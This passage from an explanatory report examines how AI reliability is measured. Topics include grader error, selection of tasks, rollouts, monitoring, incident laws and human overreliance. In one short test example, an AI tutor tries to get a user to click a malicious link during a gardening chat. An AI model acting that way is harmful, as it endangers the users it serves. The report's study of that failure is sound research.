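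The researchers did not correct these figures for the grader's errors. They compared Claude's judgements with a human's on a small set of conversations where users had given feedback, and used internal and artificial examples for the API. They describe the measure as "directionally accurate" and caution against treating it as exact. Without the grader's error rates, 67% is compatible with very different true success rates. The true rate is 57% if Claude recognises 95% of its successes and mistakes 30% of its failures for successes, but 81% if it recognises 80% of its successes and mistakes 10% of its failures for successes. The conversations also leave out mistakes that users discover later.

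The gap between the app and the API may have little to do with the quality of the answers. App users can explain what they meant and ask for changes. For each API record, the researchers saw only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

The difference is larger for long tasks. Success in the API fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In the app, success fell more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Claude also estimated how long the tasks would take a person. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of that period, was about two hours.

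### People choose which tasks to bring

Appel and colleagues point out that METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, its success rate in use will be higher than it would be on all the tasks they might have brought.

As with OpenAI's research tasks, the success rate can rise without any change in the model. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. A user who brings 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones sees a success rate of 66%. After learning what to avoid, they bring 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and the rate rises to 84%. The rate can also fall when a better model arrives. If the new model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, and the user responds by bringing 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, the rate is 65%, slightly below the original 66%.

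Experienced users get better results. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the experienced users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also accounting for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal life. The kinds of task that experienced users choose therefore explain only part of the difference.

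The rest could come from learning to write better requests, but experienced users may also pick easier tasks of the same kind. People for whom Claude worked badly may also have stopped using it. If half of new users succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 50%, the average is 65%. If the second group gives up within six months, the remaining users will average 80%, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges that its data leave out people who stopped using Claude.

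### Controlled rollouts

A company can avoid much of the selection problem by running an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets a new version while the others keep the old one. At the start, both groups bring the same mixture of tasks, so a difference in results is due to either the new version or chance.

A company testing two AI agents in actual use can compare only the outcomes it records. If an airline counts how often customers reopen a refund request, it will miss customers who accept a wrong refusal, so a more persuasive agent could seem more reliable than a more accurate one. Small improvements also take many tasks to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, a company needs about 11,000 tasks in each group.

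The difficulty of the two groups' tasks can also diverge during the test. People who get the better version may start to trust it with harder work, which lowers its success rate. Comparing only each user's first few tasks after the change reduces this problem.

### When the system or its users change

A success rate from last month may no longer apply if the model, its tools or the users have changed. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside new ones. They had built their instructions and tests around one model's behaviour, and newer models could break their agents.

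What people use AI for changes even within a week. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of Claude conversations that were personal rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If personal conversations succeeded 78% of the time and all others 61%, this shift alone would raise the overall success rate by about 2.5 points every weekend. Anthropic also reports that people increasingly use Claude as an agent for long tasks, so chat records no longer fully capture how they use it.

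The grader can change as well. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify conversations in one report and Sonnet 4.5 in the next. It had previously found that switching models can alter the results, though usually not by much. A company can measure this effect by having the new grader reclassify a set of old conversations. To separate changes in the model being studied from changes in its users, the company can save a random sample of requests and run each new version of that model on them.

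Pan, Hong and Xie recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs, including how often it declines a task or a person overrules it. A company doing this has to balance false alarms against slow detection. If an agent normally fails on 4% of tasks and staff check 500 tasks a day, the daily failure rate will usually vary between 2.3% and 5.7% by chance. An increase to 5% wouldn't stand out on any one day, but it would probably show up in the weekly rate, which usually stays within 0.7 percentage points of the true rate.

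### Incident reports

Reports of serious failures can reveal problems that no tester thought of and help engineers find their causes. But like the database of invented court cases, they don't give a failure rate without a record of how much people used the system, as Pan, Hong and Xie warn. If people report incidents equally well for two assistants, one with 30 incidents in ten million uses is more reliable than one with ten incidents in a million, even though the second would look safer in a list of incidents.

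Self-driving cars are an exception because companies testing them in California had to report their mileage. Pan, Hong and Xie analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when test cars from four companies left self-driving mode. The companies ranked in a different order by events per mile than by total number of events.

Even with the mileage, chance variation could look like improvement. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events had been independent. Once the researchers allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the fall from chance. The rates for two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, still showed improvement.

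Some laws now require AI developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model in a way that causes injury or death. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These laws mainly cover severe harm, so the reports won't show how often an assistant gives a wrong refund or invents a citation. Under SB 53, developers must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but they don't have to state how many times people had used the model.

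## What helps people judge AI reliability better?

To help people decide when to accept an AI system's answer, researchers have tried giving them explanations, making them pause, showing them accuracy figures and training them. Whether a method seems to work depends partly on what the researchers measure.

### Measuring whether people accept the right answers

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor test, because they may trust it simply for agreeing with them. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour instead. In 20 of them, participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. If the person and the AI agree from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. Researchers therefore look at the disagreements and calculate two scores:

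- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

A method that improves only one of these scores may just be changing how often people accept advice of any kind. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them:

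| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 80% | 60% | 68 |
| A warning that makes the person reject everything more often | 60% | 40% | 60 |
| Help that exposes only the AI's errors | 80% | 40% | 74 |

The warning reduces overreliance by a third but leaves the person with eight fewer right answers. If the AI had been right on only 30 of the questions, the same warning would have raised the person's right answers from 52 to 60. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these effects by measuring two losses, one from accepting advice too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell good advice from bad.

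*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested, on 400 people, three ways to improve how people rely on AI, including a permanent disclaimer and highlights on words the model was unsure about. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally didn't make people better at relying on the right answers. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice.

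### Explanations

Early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the participants. Anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test.

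On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations that a person had prepared were no better.

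One exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI had low confidence. People agreed with these low-confidence answers less often but were no more accurate overall, since they still had to find a better answer after rejecting the AI's. The AI was a small language model whose explanations mostly consisted of highlighted words, so the results may not apply to the fluent explanations of current chatbots. But Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional model Theta also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

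### Thinking before accepting

People may rely less on an AI's wrong answers if they have to think about the question first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, participants had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

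| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Overreliance fell by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain from lower overreliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) also describes how methods like these reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This trade-off can still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

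The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but no more likely to follow its right ones, so a design that increased trust could have made their decisions worse.

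### Accuracy figures and training

A more specific way to help is to tell people which tasks the AI does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 people each classify 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate. A third group had the same help and also saw how accurate the AI was on two kinds of example it often got wrong, which together made up ten of the 30.

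These descriptions could improve accuracy because people corrected some of the mistakes they had been warned about and relied on the AI more when there was no warning. The benefit depended on the task, because a warning adds little if the mistake is already obvious or the person doesn't know the right answer. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement. Each group had only 25 people per task, which makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

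People can also learn an AI's weaknesses before they start using it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), this kind of training raised accuracy by 5.4% on an image task. It had no effect on exam questions, where the AI was 20 points more accurate than people. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), about half the participants used examples to work out where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved.

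The evidence for general training in using AI is weaker. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But it cites a 2025 experiment by Aru and others in which a short course did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that most evidence on training for educators comes from knowledge tests, interviews and self-reports. They instead trained 87 university educators and analysed more than 17,000 messages involving the 214 chatbots the educators built. The educators' tests did not match how other people used the chatbots. A course on AI therefore also needs to teach people to test a system with the requests it will receive in use.

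### Splitting a task into parts

Another approach is to give people only the parts of a task that are difficult for the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 122 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it had high confidence in, left the rest to a person and combined the answers. In a separate condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.

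| People's accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Saw the AI's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. They report that people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. But people were no less accurate with wrong suggestions than with no help. The confidence intervals for the two gains also overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

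Splitting the questions did not produce this pattern, but it didn't make people more accurate either. When the AI was right, they scored 7.7 points lower than people without help, though this difference could be due to chance.

Splitting questions into parts worked better on those that required looking up several separate facts, where the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% without help. It failed completely on questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was suspicious. People therefore need to check that the parts cover the original question.

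### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation above the other's. Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and draws on 420 papers:

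| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, therefore, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The lower row of the update uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so few of its results are likely to involve the latest models.

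The 2024 analysis found that the effect of combining people and AI depends on which is better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues had examples of both. With hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. With birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

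Combining people and AI also seemed to work better for creative tasks (an average effect of +0.19, not significantly above zero) than for decisions (−0.27). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but it tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons.

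Even a good method for choosing between human and AI answers can add little accuracy when the AI is much stronger. Across all the questions Xu and colleagues used to test such combinations, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect choices between the two answers would have reached 77.8%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%.

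A company can't assume that adding a reviewer will make an accurate AI system more accurate. But these comparisons don't mean that companies should remove people whenever an AI scores higher. Someone has to test both to know which is better, and a person may prevent a disaster that average accuracy doesn't reflect.

### Making failures easier to predict

Developers could instead make the AI's failures easier to predict. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people work best with systems whose errors follow a simple, consistent rule. The airline's steady agent is an example, because a clerk only needs to remember that it fails on partner tickets.

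A system can be predictable even if it fails on different tasks than a person would. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept an unexpected pattern of failure if it is clear enough to learn. This could explain why, in their experiment, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, but they haven't tested the explanation.

Making an AI's failures resemble human ones could also make it less useful. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 of 100 questions right. If they miss the same 20, choosing between their answers can't produce more than 80 right answers. If they miss entirely different questions, someone who always picked the correct answer would get all 100 right. The most useful system would therefore fail only where people succeed, and make it obvious when it is likely to fail.

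Developers could also fix the failures they know about, but according to Cabrera and colleagues, this can take a lot of new data and cause new failures elsewhere. They recommend giving users new descriptions whenever the model changes, because an update can make users' knowledge of the old version misleading.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking an answer can take so long that using AI saves no time. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, the AI succeeds with probability *p*, and writing the request and checking the result take *c* minutes. If the person has to start again after a failure, the expected time with AI is

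*c* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

Using an AI saves time on average only if writing the request and checking the result take less time than doing the task by hand, multiplied by the AI's chance of getting it right. For a task that takes an hour by hand and that the AI gets right 80% of the time, the limit is 48 minutes. This is easy to meet if the user can check a formula by testing it on a few numbers, but not if checking a summary means rereading a long report. The calculation assumes that the check catches every error and that a failed attempt is useless.

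Making answers easier to check can help more than telling people to be careful. Xu and colleagues found that AI suggestions helped when they directed people to the relevant part of a long text, which people could then read. On tedious questions, people tended to use wrong suggestions as a shortcut. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when the benefit of getting the answer right clearly outweighs the effort.

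### Deciding whether to hand over a recurring task

Someone who wants to give an AI system a regular task can test it on past examples first. Suppose an office manager wants it to enter supplier invoices into the accounts. No experiment appears to have tested the following steps as a whole, but each addresses a problem that researchers have found:

1. Decide what counts as an error and how much harm it does. If a wrong entry costs nine times as much as a right one saves, the system must succeed at least 90% of the time.
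2. Collect past cases with known right answers, including awkward ones, and group them by type. The manager might choose 50 ordinary invoices and ten in foreign currencies. Predicting the results for each group beforehand will show whether the manager's expectations are accurate.
3. Run the cases with the same model, instructions and tools that the system will use at work. Repeat some of them, and reword a few requests.
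4. Compare each group with the threshold. If all 50 ordinary invoices are correct, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 6%, which is good enough. If only six of the ten foreign invoices are correct, a person should keep doing those.
5. Time the whole process, including writing requests, checking entries and correcting mistakes. If it takes longer than doing the work by hand, there may be no reason to hand it over.
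6. Limit the damage from errors too rare to appear in 60 cases. The system could prepare entries without being able to delete records or send payments.
7. Keep checking a random sample after handing over the task. The checker should work out the right entry before looking at the AI's version. Repeat the test when the model, the instructions or the kind of invoice changes.
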